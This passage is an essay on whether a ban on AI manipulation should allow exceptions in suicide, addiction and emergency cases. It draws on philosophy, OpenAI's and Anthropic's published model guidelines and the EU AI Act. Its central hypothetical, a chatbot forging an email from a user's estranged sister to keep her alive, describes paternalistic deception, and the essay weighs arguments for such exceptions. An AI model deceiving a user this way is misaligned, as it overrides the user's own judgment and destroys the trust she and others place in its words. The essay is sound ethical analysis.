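# Hard cases for a ban on manipulation by AI: suicide, radicalization, addiction and emergencies

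## What a ban on manipulation forbids and what it allows

A ban on manipulation by AI forbids AI systems from influencing people by tricking them or pressing on their weaknesses. AI companies have put such rules into the documents that describe how their models should behave, and the European Union has put one into law. Few people object when the rule stops a chatbot from frightening a pensioner into buying insurance. People start to object when manipulation would help its target, such as someone who is near suicide, is drawn to violent extremism, has an addiction, or has only seconds to get out of danger.

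Suppose a woman tells a chatbot at two in the morning that she plans to kill herself before daylight. The chatbot gives her the number of a crisis line, but she says she won't call. It reminds her that she has come through nights like this before, and she replies that this is why she is tired. Nothing true that it says changes her mind. Earlier she mentioned a sister who has not spoken to her for a year. The chatbot has access to her inbox, so it could claim that the sister has just written, asking to see her tomorrow. No such message exists, but the lie might persuade her to wait until then. A ban on manipulation forbids it. How much the ban limits the chatbot's ability to help her depends on what else it forbids, and so on what counts as manipulation.

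### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers usually place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about how to distinguish it from either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most of the proposed accounts into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

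Taken literally, "bypassing reason" covers subliminal messages and hypnosis but almost nothing that people do to each other in ordinary life. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend a looser account, which defines manipulation as influence that the target is unaware of and could not easily become aware of. The invented email fits this definition. But most people would also call a teenager manipulative for nagging a parent for a new phone, or a friend for trying to make someone feel guilty, and neither of them hides anything. An even looser account that counts every non-rational influence is too broad, because it would include graphic pictures of what smoking does and wearing a good suit to an interview. One can reply that emotions are often rational too, but then one has to say which emotional appeals are manipulative, which is the question the account was supposed to answer.

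The trickery account does answer it. On this account, manipulation gives a person a faulty state of mind of any sort, including the false beliefs that deception produces. Robert Noggle set out the standards in 1996. A belief is faulty if it is false, attention is faulty if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice, and an emotion is faulty if it does not suit the situation. Fear is therefore faulty only if it is out of proportion to the danger. Defenders of the account still disagree about whether to apply the influencer's own standard or an objective one. An honest mistake can count as manipulation only under the objective standard. Open pressure is a bigger problem for the account, since nagging and emotional blackmail need not create a faulty state of mind.

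The pressure account starts from those tactics and places manipulation on a scale from persuasion, which exerts no pressure, to coercion, which exerts the most. In an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor makes it clear to a patient that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. The patient does not think the drug is the best course and could refuse it, but takes it to stay on good terms. Joel Rudinow took a narrower view, counting pressure as manipulation only when it plays on some supposed weakness that leaves the target unable to resist. Most writers who hold a pressure account claim only that some manipulation is pressure, so they can also count trickery as manipulation.

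It would be odd, though, if "manipulation" covered two unrelated things, trickery and pressure. Noggle's more recent "Mistake Account" (2025) tries to join them by treating both as ways of inducing mistakes. Trickery induces a faulty state of mind, and pressure induces akratic choice, which means acting against one's own better judgment. Shlomo Cohen plausibly doubts that pressure works this way. A parent who gives in to nagging and buys the phone because a quiet house is worth the price has not obviously made a mistake.

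A rule for AI systems does not have to wait for this dispute to end, because it can cover both trickery and pressure. A workable definition of manipulation is influence that works by tricking a person into a faulty belief, emotion or focus of attention, or by pressure that exploits a weakness, rather than by giving good reasons. Honest persuasion is open influence through true statements, sound reasons and emotional appeals that fit the facts. The definition of manipulation does not require intent, which makes it easier to apply to machines. An algorithm that tries out many notifications and keeps the ones that hold users longest may settle on some that anyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Philosophers disagree about whether such a system manipulates in the full sense, but the definition can be applied without settling that question because it depends on how the influence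 works.

### How wrong manipulation is

Few philosophers defend the view that manipulation is absolutely wrong, meaning that no consequence could ever justify it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this view with the case of a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and an interrogator who could manipulate her into revealing where it is. Hardly anyone thinks that the interrogator must refrain from manipulating her.

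A milder view is that manipulation is pro tanto wrong, meaning that it always counts morally against an act, though stronger reasons can outweigh it. The interrogator may go ahead, but asking a plain question would have been better if it would have got the answer. The view that manipulation is only prima facie wrong is milder still. It presumes that manipulation is wrong, but some situations, such as bluffing at poker, cancel that presumption completely, so that nothing counts against the act. Marcia Baron combines the two views, holding that some manipulation is innocent, as in games, and the rest is pro tanto wrong.

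Much of the pro tanto view's appeal comes from cases of paternalistic manipulation, which means manipulating someone for their own good. Suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. Many people would say that the friend did right on balance but that an honest way of helping her would have been better. Both reactions make sense if manipulation is pro tanto wrong. On Massimo Renzo's account, the wrong that remains is that the friend, even when serving the woman's own goal, does not treat her as free to choose whether and how to pursue it. Cohen rejects this approach and holds that manipulation is not even typically bad. But he counts much everyday tact as manipulation, such as quietly calming someone's insecurities to ease a conversation, so part of the disagreement is about what the word covers.

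Someone can consistently hold that manipulation is only pro tanto wrong and still want an absolute ban on manipulation by AI, even where a single act of manipulation would do more good than harm. The pro tanto view applies to a single act judged with all the facts known, while the ban is a rule for a system that has to act without them. The chatbot cannot tell how close the woman is to acting, whether one more honest reply would have reached her, or what she will do at noon when she finds that there is no email. It would make the same guess in many other conversations, and some of those guesses would be wrong. Similarly, a hospital can forbid its pharmacists to hand out morphine without a prescription even though everyone who works there can imagine a night when doing so would be right.

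### Borderline techniques

Most of what a worried friend would do in a crisis falls between calm, logical argument and outright lying. The table applies the definitions above to seven techniques.

| Technique | Honest persuasion when | Manipulation when |
|---|---|---|
| True emotional appeal | the feeling fits the facts | it stirs up a feeling out of proportion to the facts |
| Graphic warning | it shows a real and likely result | it presents a rare result as the usual one |
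| Framing | the speaker gives both figures: 90% survive, 10% die | the speaker picks one figure because it tilts the choice |
| Repeated urging | each attempt adds something, or the person has left the matter open | it wears the person down until giving in is easier |
| Guilt | the person is about to do a serious wrong and the guilt matches it | the guilt is undeserved or excessive |
| False reassurance | never; the honest version gives the real odds | always |
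| Invented facts | never, outside fiction or play that both sides recognize | always |

Framing is the hardest row to apply. A surgeon has to mention either survival or death first, but choosing the order deliberately can still be manipulative. Some defenders of "nudges" (small design choices that steer people without forcing them) disagree, because some order is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with a good analogy. Everybody on a packed train bumps into somebody, but this does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. The row for guilt is also difficult, because a true statement can still be manipulative. It may be true that the woman's death would devastate her sister, but a chatbot that pressed the point could still make the woman feel guilt she does not deserve.

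Even if the ban covers the doubtful cases, it still allows a lot. The chatbot may ask her directly about suicide. It may tell her that her life matters, ask her to wait until morning, and ask again if she wavers. It may bring up anything true that she has said about people she loves. It cannot falsely claim that her sister has written, but it can ask whether she would like to write to her sister and offer to draft the message. It may also hand her over to a human who can help, so long as it does not trick her into it. Baron describes manipulativeness as one extreme and the opposite extreme as also a vice. That opposite vice is holding back useful advice or failing to stop a guest from driving home drunk. People who object to a ban often imagine a chatbot with the opposite vice, one that recites a phone number and falls silent, but no ban on manipulation requires this.

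### Two existing rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave. In the edition of 27 October 2025, OpenAI promises not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation, for undermining human autonomy". The section "Don't have an agenda" forbids the model to steer users toward its own goals, and lists psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as forms of steering.

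The rule against lying is stricter than the ban on manipulation but ranks below it. By default the model may not tell intentional untruths, including white lies, or deliberately withhold information that would materially change what the user understands. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will forgive him. OpenAI marks the answer "I'm sure she'll forgive you" as a violation because the model lied to reduce his anxiety. But the rule is at what OpenAI calls user level, which means that explicit instructions from OpenAI, a developer or the user can override it, while hints from context cannot. So the model may not decide by itself to tell a kind lie, but a company that builds a product on the model can order some untruths, such as denying any knowledge of which model the product runs on. On a plain reading, a user could also switch off the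 default by asking in advance for comforting lies. Separate rules cover violent extremism and imminent physical harm.

This edition also limits honest persuasion. If a user's request seems to conflict with the user's own long-term goals, the model may point this out briefly, but must then respect the decision without becoming "annoying, persistent, or argumentative". This is a guideline, the weakest kind of rule in the document, and OpenAI does allow persuasion on request. For example, a user who writes that taxes are bad and asks the model to change his mind should get arguments. Still, if a model gives up too early on someone in trouble, the cause may be a rule like this one rather than the ban on manipulation.

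OpenAI has since added principles for teenage users (December 2025) and a section on being clear about capabilities and limits (August 2026) to the document, according to its *Model Release Notes*. A larger revision, presented in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* on 29 October 2026, arranges the guidance around five values, including honesty and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) defines honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, and supporting agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), compared the text with an earlier edition and found the opening commitments unchanged and user-level rules still open to explicit override. He also quotes a new passage that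 bears directly on paternalistic manipulation. It says that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". The model may raise what the user might regret, but it may not treat its prediction of the user's later view as a decision already made.

The European rule is law and works quite differently. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it when all of these conditions hold:

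- The system uses subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The objective or the effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing a person's or a group's ability to make an informed decision.
- People therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to somebody else.

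The last condition, serious harm, matters most in the hard cases. The invented email is purposefully deceptive, impairs an informed decision, and is meant to bring about a decision that the woman would not otherwise take. But if that decision is to stay alive, and no serious harm follows from the lie, Article 5(1)(a) does not prohibit the email. A recital to the Act separately allows for lawful medical treatment. OpenAI's honesty rule forbids the same email unless someone with the authority to do so has explicitly told the model to lie.

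### Measuring what a ban costs

People who put the cost of a ban high often compare the lie with doing nothing. The right comparison is with the best thing that the ban still permits. The forgone benefit of a ban in a given case is the good that manipulation would have achieved beyond that alternative:

forgone benefit = (*p*ₘ − *p*ₐ) × *V* − *H*

Here *p*ₘ is the chance of a good outcome if the system manipulates, *p*ₐ is the chance with the best permitted alternative, *V* is the value of what is at stake, and *H* is the expected harm from the manipulation itself. For example, the woman may lose trust in anyone who offers help once she discovers the lie.

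The figures in this example are invented. Suppose *V* is 100 units for getting through the night and *H* is 2 units. Suppose also that her chance of getting through the night is 76% with the false email, 70% with the best honest conversation, and 40% with silence. The forgone benefit is (0.76 − 0.70) × 100 − 2 = 4 units. Comparing the lie with silence instead gives (0.76 − 0.40) × 100 − 2 = 34 units, more than eight times as much. If *H* is 8 units, the forgone benefit is −2 units, so the ban spares her a net harm.

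The measure counts only consequences. Anyone who thinks that manipulation is pro tanto wrong, apart from the harm it does, will want the result to be more than barely positive before it justifies the lie, and the formula doesn't specify how much more. When *V* is a human life, even a gap of one percentage point between *p*ₘ and *p*ₐ is worth a great deal, provided that the gap exists and favors manipulation.

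## The case for allowing manipulation when a life is at stake

A rule needs a strong defence if following it means giving up even a small chance of saving a life, and people who want an exception doubt that a ban on manipulation has one. They point out that almost nobody holds humans to such a ban. Few people, for example, would object to an interrogator manipulating a suspect into revealing where a bomb is hidden.

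The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the lives at stake and the captive's own evil intention might outweigh the wrong done to her. Only the first applies to a woman near suicide, who threatens nobody else and has done nothing to forfeit honest treatment. But the interrogator uses the captive to help strangers, while the chatbot would lie to the woman for her own sake. Defenders of an exception think this makes the lie easier to justify, though liberals have traditionally thought it makes the lie harder to justify. A competent adult may refuse a life-saving operation but may not keep the location of a bomb secret, because danger to others is an ordinary reason to override someone's choice and danger to oneself is not. Anyone who argues from the captive's case to the woman's therefore has to explain when outsiders may override a person's choice for that person's own good.

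One answer is that a lie might undermine the woman's autonomy for a night but preserve it for decades, since she can make no choices if she dies. People who think autonomy should be respected now, rather than maximized over a lifetime, will not accept that trade. Sarah Buss denies that manipulation takes autonomy away. She argues that the target still makes her own choice, and that a rational person would not object to every manipulative influence, because even courtship is full of them. But someone who makes a choice because of a forged email is less able to get what she actually wants, which looks like a loss of autonomy.

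### Kantian paternalism

The philosopher Michael Cholbi, in *Kantian paternalism and suicide intervention*, gives a more careful answer. It has five steps:

1. Liberty matters because of rational autonomy, the capacity to set one's own ends and act for reasons. Paternalism is wrong when it replaces a person's own view of what is good with somebody else's.
2. Rational autonomy involves two powers. People form a conception of the good, meaning the aims and commitments that make their lives meaningful to them, and they choose means to it.
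3. Outsiders must never impose a better conception of the good. Someone who lives to count blades of grass has the same protection as someone who lives to save the rainforests.
4. Outsiders may sometimes interfere with the choice of means, but only when something such as a mental disorder has distorted the person's reasoning. They must leave ordinary mistakes alone. Everyone makes those, and a licence to correct them would leave people very little freedom.
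5. Even then, the interference must have a reasonable chance of protecting ends that are central to the person's life, and its costs, including the cost to autonomy, must not outweigh the benefit.

Suppose a man who wants a secure retirement is about to put all his savings into one company. His friends may argue with him but must not block the transfer if he understands the risk and is making a mistake. They may block it if a manic episode is distorting his judgment. Cholbi admits that mistakes and distortions are sometimes hard to tell apart, and leaves open which of the two weakness of will is.

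Cholbi applies this to suicide by comparing two possible lives, one that ends now and one that goes on. The shorter life is sometimes better by the person's own standards, so suicide can be rational. Cholbi does not require a terminal illness, or motives that other people understand. Usually, though, something has distorted the comparison. By most accounts, 70 to 95 percent of suicidal people have a mental illness, although Cholbi warns that this is partly circular, because suicidal thoughts are among the criteria for diagnosing several of these illnesses. Richard Brandt argued that depression makes people discount their future preferences even more steeply than usual, so they cannot picture what they would want if they lived. The harm of suicide is also "severe, irreversible, and imminent", unlike the harm of overeating, which may come from distorted reasoning too. Cholbi concludes that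 outsiders may intervene unless they have evidence that the person's reasoning is sound, but has since raised empirical doubts about intervention.

This argument is about interfering with liberty, so anyone defending the invented email has to extend it to lies. Suppose the woman wants above all to be reconciled with her sister, and depression has convinced her that this will never happen. An email that keeps her alive until morning keeps reconciliation possible. But Kantians also want people to act because they recognize good reasons, and the email gives her a false one about the thing she cares about most. A defender can answer that she is in no condition to weigh reasons tonight and that the lie keeps her alive until she is. This seems right for a lie that lasts a few hours, but it does not justify letting her plan her life around a reconciliation that her sister has never offered.

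Cholbi's argument does not justify intervening in some of the most desperate cases. In 1793 Maria von Herbert wrote to Kant about a vast emptiness inside her and a wish to shorten her pointless life. "Nothing attracts me," she wrote. A pessimist still has aims but believes they are out of reach, whereas von Herbert had no aims left. Cholbi calls her condition suicidal nihilism and argues that a Kantian paternalist may not stop someone who is in it, because she has no conception of the good that anyone could act on for her. Replying that life is valuable in itself would impose a value she does not hold, which the third step forbids. Outsiders would need a reason that is not paternalistic, such as a moral duty to go on living or their own wish that she should. Cholbi finds it puzzling that the argument does not justify saving some of the people who might gain most from rescue, but keeps it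 and suspects that nihilism would confound any justification of paternalism.

With only a few typed lines to go on, a chatbot cannot easily tell a pessimist from a nihilist. The invented email would probably work only on a pessimist, because a woman who no longer cared about anything would not wait for a message from her sister. If the lie works, she still had something to live for, and Cholbi's argument may apply. But the chatbot could have learned this by asking her whether she would like to hear from her sister.

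### Whether the manipulation still counts against the act

Even if outsiders may intervene, the manipulation may still count against what they do. On Baron's view, it does if the presumption against manipulation is merely outweighed, for example because there is no less wrongful way to prevent a great harm, but not if the situation cancels the presumption, as a poker game does. The woman has not agreed to a game in which messages from her sister may be fake, so the wrong of the email could at best be outweighed. The chatbot would have to try honest means first, and somebody would presumably owe her the truth afterwards.

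Shlomo Cohen denies that there is a general presumption against manipulation. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* (2025), he accepts that manipulation is often morally bad but argues that it is not inherently so. He argues that none of the features that could make it wrong, such as deception, exploitation and disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. He also argues that manipulation is too important to a good human life to be inherently bad, because it helps people to cooperate and to get past psychological barriers when rational persuasion fails or backfires. In *Manipulation and Respect for Persons* (2025), he adds that politeness and the protection of privacy often depend on manipulation, so manipulating people can even be a way of respecting them.

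Many ethicists disagree. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they regard manipulative content as intrinsically harmful because the people it manipulates are not in control of their own behaviour. The law is closer to Cohen's view. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) points out that much manipulation is legal, such as promising children rewards for eating their vegetables, and that it becomes a legal wrong only when someone can prove harm beyond a social wrong.

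A defender of exceptions could say that Cohen has in mind exactly this sort of case, a suicidal person whom no argument reaches. But Cohen's reasoning gives the invented email less support, because even if some manipulation involves no deception, the email does, and that deception needs its own justification. Cohen's view better supports gentler tactics, such as getting the woman through the worst hour by quietly steering the conversation towards a television series she loves.

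### The argument from coercion

A comparison with force probably persuades more people than any theory of paternalism. Many societies let police officers or doctors restrain a person who is about to attempt suicide. Restraint is frightening, sometimes injures people, and overrides their will completely. A lie that kept the same person safe until morning would not injure her and would let her stay at home. If the authorities may restrain her, it seems strange to forbid a chatbot from using a gentler method.

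*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) argues against manipulation but, perhaps unintentionally, strengthens this comparison. It holds that manipulation, lies and paternalistic coercion are wrong for similar reasons. They deprive people of agency, insult their dignity, and let an outsider choose for the person whose life is at stake, though the outsider probably knows less about that life. If force and lies are wrong for similar reasons, an emergency that excuses force should be able to excuse a lie.

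The best reply is that people can see force and contest it. If the police take a woman to hospital, she knows what is happening and can protest at once, ask for a lawyer, and complain about the officers later. A lie works only while she is unaware of it, so she can contest it only after it has worked, and only if she finds out. Because force is visible, the people who use it usually need legal authority and have to justify their actions. Nobody has given a chatbot comparable authority to deceive. Renzo's account of manipulation suggests another difference. Someone who restrains the woman acts against her will but leaves her judgment alone, while a manipulator uses her own reasoning to carry out his plan.

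Defenders of an exception can answer some of these objections. The objection about visibility applies to trickery but not to open pressure, because a chatbot that keeps pressing on the woman's guilt hides nothing. A company could also record every lie, tell the woman the truth within a day or two, and let an outside reviewer judge what the system did. She could contest the lie afterwards, as people do with most uses of force. But word would get around, and the next person who turns to the chatbot in a crisis may already have read that it lies to suicidal users.

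The comparison also depends on having no time to talk. Cholbi discusses John Stuart Mill's example of a person about to cross an unsafe bridge. Mill thought that a bystander with no time to give a warning may seize the person, because the person does not want to fall into the river. If the fall is not certain, the bystander may only warn, unless the person is a child, is delirious, or is too agitated or absorbed to reflect. The woman may well be too agitated to reflect. But a chatbot talking to her hours before daylight has time for more than a warning, and it may be able to alert someone who could physically stop her. The argument from coercion is therefore strongest when honest conversation has failed and no rescuer can find her. If a rescuer can reach her, the lie is less necessary because the rescuer may use force.

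### Forms an exception could take

Under the simplest exception, the system would weigh each case and manipulate whenever refusing would forgo a large enough benefit. This fits the view that manipulation is pro tanto wrong, but it requires more precision than any chatbot has. With the invented figures used earlier, the forgone benefit was 4 units. If the system has overestimated the false email's chance of success by only five percentage points, the true result is (0.71 − 0.70) × 100 − 2 = −1, and the lie does net harm. It seems unlikely that anyone could estimate a stranger's chances that precisely from a conversation.

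An emergency threshold would replace this calculation with a test. One based on Cholbi's conditions and Baron's might permit manipulation only when:

- The threatened harm is severe, irreversible and imminent.
- There is strong evidence that something has distorted the person's reasoning.
- Honest attempts have failed, and no human responder can get there in time.
- The manipulation has a reasonable chance of working, and it ends when the emergency does.

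A reviewer could check afterwards whether the system had followed such a test, which is much harder with open-ended weighing. But the system would still have to judge whether the conditions hold, with the same limited information. The threshold would also exclude most of the cases people raise alongside suicide. Addiction usually does its damage over years, and someone drifting towards extremism may be months away from violence or may never commit any. Dropping the word "imminent" would include these cases, but it would also permit manipulation over long stretches of ordinary life.

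Consent given in advance seems to avoid the objection from autonomy. People call such an agreement a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast while he listened to the Sirens and told them to ignore any later order to release him. In a good month, the woman might tell the chatbot to deceive her if she ever plans to kill herself again. OpenAI's October 2025 rules apparently don't rule this out. Cholbi holds that an intervention with the person's actual consent is, in an important sense, not interference.

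However, Cholbi also holds that an intervention must be justifiable to the person as she is when it happens, not to a past self whose outlook she has abandoned. The woman's agreement in March therefore does not settle what others may do to her in November, though it is good evidence of what she cares about. That evidence helps to justify intervening if depression has only hidden those ends from her, but the agreement cannot justify it if she has really given them up.

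Consenting to a lie in advance also tends to stop the lie from working. The ropes held Ulysses even though he knew about them, but a woman who has authorized fake good news has a reason to doubt all good news, including a real email from her sister. Advance consent works better for open pressure. She could ask the chatbot to keep urging her to phone a friend however often she refuses, and knowing about the arrangement would not stop it from working.

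### The medical-treatment exception in EU law

An exception for medical treatment would rely on the rules that already govern doctors and therapists. The European Union considered including one in the AI Act, and commentators have confused the proposal with the law. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* file, members voted in June 2023 by 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, for a set of amendments to the draft Act. They then sent the text back to committee as a position for negotiations with the other EU institutions.

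*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) reproduces the relevant amendment. It bans harmful subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques, but exempts systems "intended to be used for approved therapeutical purposes" from the ban on subliminal techniques if the people exposed give specific informed consent. Read literally, the exemption does not cover manipulative or deceptive techniques that are not subliminal. An approved therapy app could have shown a consenting patient images too brief to notice, for example, but it could not have forged an email.

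The negotiators did not keep this exemption in Article 5. They put a sentence about medical treatment in the preamble instead, which appears in the European Commission's *Recital 29*. It provides that the bans "should not affect lawful practices in the context of medical treatment", and gives psychological treatment of a mental disease and physical rehabilitation as examples. The two texts differ in almost every respect:

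| | Parliament's amendment, 2023 | Recital 29, as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Proposed exemption inside Article 5 | Aid to interpreting Article 5 |
| Influence covered | Subliminal techniques | Manipulative and exploitative practices generally |
| Setting | Approved therapeutic purposes | Medical treatment that follows the law and medical standards |
| Consent | A condition of the exemption | An example of what the law or medical standards may require |

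*The therapeutic caveat*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, mistakenly attributes Parliament's exemption to the "final draft" of the law and applies it to manipulation and persuasion in general. But it rightly warns that companies could stretch the meaning of "therapeutic purposes", or put therapeutic claims into their terms of service to excuse manipulation. Most mental health apps have no clinical validation.

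The enacted recital gives companies less room for a broad interpretation. In EU law, a recital helps courts interpret the articles but cannot create an exemption by itself. This one protects only practices that are already lawful, so it does not cover a therapist's lie that medical law forbids. It also does not apply to a woman typing to a general-purpose chatbot at night, because she is not receiving medical treatment. The recital matters more for a treatment that doctors may lawfully give but that meets every condition of the ban, including a risk of serious harm.

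Under the European Commission's guidance, a therapeutic purpose does not by itself make manipulation acceptable. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* of February 2025 apply the prohibitions to general-purpose chatbots and say that providers should build in safeguards against harmful manipulation. They also recommend reading the prohibitions narrowly, partly because of the high fines, which can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is more. A guide on the Future of Life Institute's site artificialintelligenceact.eu quotes the Commission's example of a therapeutic chatbot that the Act would ban. The chatbot offers mental health support to people with mental disabilities, but exploits their limited intellectual capacities to sell them expensive medical products or nudge them into harmful behaviour.

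According to the same guide, a chatbot counts as a medical device only if its intended use includes a specific medical purpose. Regulators infer that purpose partly from the maker's instructions and advertising. A company that markets its chatbot only for well-being may therefore not have to follow the rules for medical devices, but it would struggle to argue that the chatbot's lies are part of a medical treatment.

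## The case for a ban without exceptions

Some people want AI systems never to manipulate anyone because they think manipulation is wrong whatever it achieves. Others accept that it is sometimes right, but expect a system that never manipulates to do better overall than one that judges each case for itself. Few philosophers hold the first view. The best-known similar view is Immanuel Kant's ban on lying, and the usual objection to that ban supports the invented email less than one might expect.

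### Kant and the murderer at the door

In a 1797 essay, Kant imagined a murderer who comes to your door and asks whether the friend he wants to kill is hiding inside. Kant held that you may not lie, even if only a lie could save your friend. Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant’s ‘murderer at the door’*, writes that no other work of Kant's has scared so many students off his moral theory, and that interpreters call it "grotesque" or "morally perverse". Mertens (2016), in *On Kant’s Duty to Speak the Truth*, thinks nobody can salvage the position, although it helps to explain why Kant made truthfulness a condition of any legal order.

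Kant's argument is partly about responsibility. Suppose you tell the murderer that your friend has gone out. Without your knowledge, your friend really has left, and the murderer meets him in the street and kills him. Kant would hold you responsible for the death, because if you had told the truth, the neighbours might have caught the murderer while he searched the house. Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, explains that people who are told the truth make their own decision about what to do, but a liar takes that decision away from them and so is responsible for the results. By this reasoning, a company whose chatbot invents an email from the woman's sister is responsible if she drives to her sister's house at dawn and nobody lets her in. But Korsgaard also finds it grotesque to tell the murderer the truth and then deny responsibility for the death. It would sound grotesque in much the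 same way if a company let the woman die and defended itself by pointing to its honesty.

Korsgaard's main claim is that two of Kant's principles give different verdicts on lying to the murderer. The Formula of Universal Law requires people to act only on policies that everyone could follow. On Korsgaard's reading, a lie breaks this rule if it would stop working once everyone in the same situation told it. A false promise to repay a loan breaks it, since lenders would not believe such promises if everyone made them. The lie to the murderer does not break it, because he presumably hides his purpose and assumes you don't know it, so he would believe you even if everyone lied to murderers. *Kantian Maxims and Lying* argues instead that even the Formula of Universal Law commits Kant to his ban on lying.

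The Formula of Humanity, which forbids using people merely as means, is stricter. Korsgaard takes it to rule out any act that the other person could not agree to because the act depends on their ignorance or powerlessness. All deceptive lies depend on ignorance, as do some milder habits, such as embellishing a story to get the reaction one wants, so the argument against lying also applies to manipulation. The formula also bears on the comparison with police officers who restrain a suicidal person. Kant thought lying was worse in itself than force because it uses a person's reason, rather than their body, as a tool.

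Korsgaard reconciles the two principles by treating the Formula of Humanity as an ideal for how people should treat each other when things go reasonably well, and the Formula of Universal Law as a minimum that holds even when they don't. If living up to the ideal would make you a "tool of evil", you may fall back on the minimum. You may therefore lie to the murderer, much as you may meet force with force. Self-respect and the duty to help your friend both give you reasons to lie.

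This defence does not carry over easily to the invented email, because the woman is not deceiving anyone or trying to use the chatbot's honesty against a victim. Korsgaard allows that the ideal can also give implausible answers when the obstacle is nature rather than another person, and severe depression might be such an obstacle. But the lie would still have to meet the minimum. Korsgaard notes that her argument fails if the murderer openly announces his intention, since he would then expect a lie. The woman has also announced her intention. If everyone answered such announcements with invented good news, people who made them would stop believing good news.

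### An absolute rule for paternalistic lies

Stokke's *Paternalistic Lying and Deception* shows how someone could reject Kant's verdict on the murderer and still hold that nobody may ever lie to a person for that person's own good. If people have an absolute right to govern their own lives, a lie that stops the woman violates that right, but a lie that stops a murderer does not, because his decision to kill somebody else is not a decision about his own life.

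A ban without exceptions is harder to defend in cases like Stokke's example of a husband who fears that his wife may attempt suicide and lies to her about what is in the house. If the lie keeps her alive, it is hard to believe that it harmed her more than it helped. Thomas Hill defends a right to autonomy but allows interference when it is needed to "avert a major disaster". This narrow exception would not normally cover a woman who hides information from her roommate to stop her going back to an ex-boyfriend, but it could plausibly cover the husband. Others think that the husband's lie is harder to justify than the lie to the murderer, because it interferes with his wife's control of her own life as well as deceiving her. That gives him a stronger reason not to lie, but not one that outweighs every possible benefit.

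According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an absolute ban on manipulation is as unappealing as Kant's absolute ban on lying. This seems right when we judge single acts. To make a better case for the ban, its defenders have to accept that some of the acts it forbids would have been right.

### Why a firm rule might do better

Anthropic's *Claude's constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, generally favors judgment over rules. But it accepts that clear rules make most sense when errors are very serious, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. All three conditions plausibly hold when a chatbot talks to a suicidal stranger. The third would matter if, for example, a man told the chatbot that his former wife would kill herself unless it tricked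 her into phoning him.

But Anthropic also warns that rules can fail when people follow them rigidly in cases where they don't serve their purpose. Philosophers call it rule worship to keep a rule when breaking it would plainly do good. Anyone who defends a ban without exceptions has to answer this charge, whatever their argument.

#### The manipulator is a poor judge

1. An exception does good only if whoever applies it can tell justified manipulation from the rest.
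2. Those who are about to manipulate someone tend to overrate their reasons and underrate the costs.
3. In a crisis, nobody else checks the decision beforehand.
4. An exception will therefore let through a good deal of unjustified manipulation, and a ban may do better overall.

The second premise draws on the philosopher Sissela Bok's book *Lying* (1978). In *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*, Fullinwider summarizes her point that people planning a lie easily persuade themselves that it serves a good cause, but people who have been lied to seldom agree that the lie was justified. Bok's example is a recruiter who invented faults in job candidates to see how their referees would react. The recruiter was proud of the method and had apparently never imagined someone spreading such rumours about her.

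Good intentions do not solve the problem. Doctors used to keep bad news from patients because they believed patients would rather not know. *Should non-disclosures be considered as morally equivalent to lies* (Cox and Fritz, 2016) reports that research has repeatedly shown this belief to be false. A 1978 review of Bok's book in The New York Review of Books describes a similar case in politics. President Lyndon Johnson campaigned in 1964 as the candidate of peace while the government considered escalating the war in Vietnam. The reasons for hiding this sounded respectable: opponents would distort the truth, there was no time to educate the public, and the plans might still change. A chatbot could justify the invented email in almost the same way, by saying that the woman would misread the truth tonight, that there is no time to reason with her, and that she may feel differently tomorrow.

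A chatbot doesn't run for office, so it may not have some of this bias. But the company behind it has interests, and even a disinterested system would learn little from the results of its lies. If the woman is alive in the morning, the lie will seem to have worked, although she might have lived without it.

A critic can reply that this argument supports better judges rather than a ban. Suppose a clinician on duty has read the conversation, agrees that honesty isn't working and approves the email. Someone independent has now checked the decision, so refusing to send it looks like following a rule for its own sake. But in this case, a clinician who has time to approve a lie probably also has time to talk to the woman.

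#### Exceptions spread

1. The reasons for one benevolent lie apply almost as strongly to a slightly less urgent case.
2. No clear line marks the point at which they become too weak.
3. People who have accepted one such lie find the next one easier to accept.
4. A narrow exception therefore tends to widen, and trust suffers even if the first lie was justified.

The worry that exceptions will spread is very old. Dalrymple's *Paternalistic over-ride* (2011) describes a letter in which Saint Augustine asked whether one may hide a son's death from a father so ill that the news could harm him. Augustine sympathized but said no, partly because scripture forbids lying and partly because lies for good causes would soon spread and make it harder for people to trust each other. Korsgaard objects for a similar reason to the common idea that people may break a moral rule when the consequences of keeping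 it would be "very bad". The idea does not settle how bad they must be, and if very bad consequences justify breaking the rule, slightly bad ones might too.

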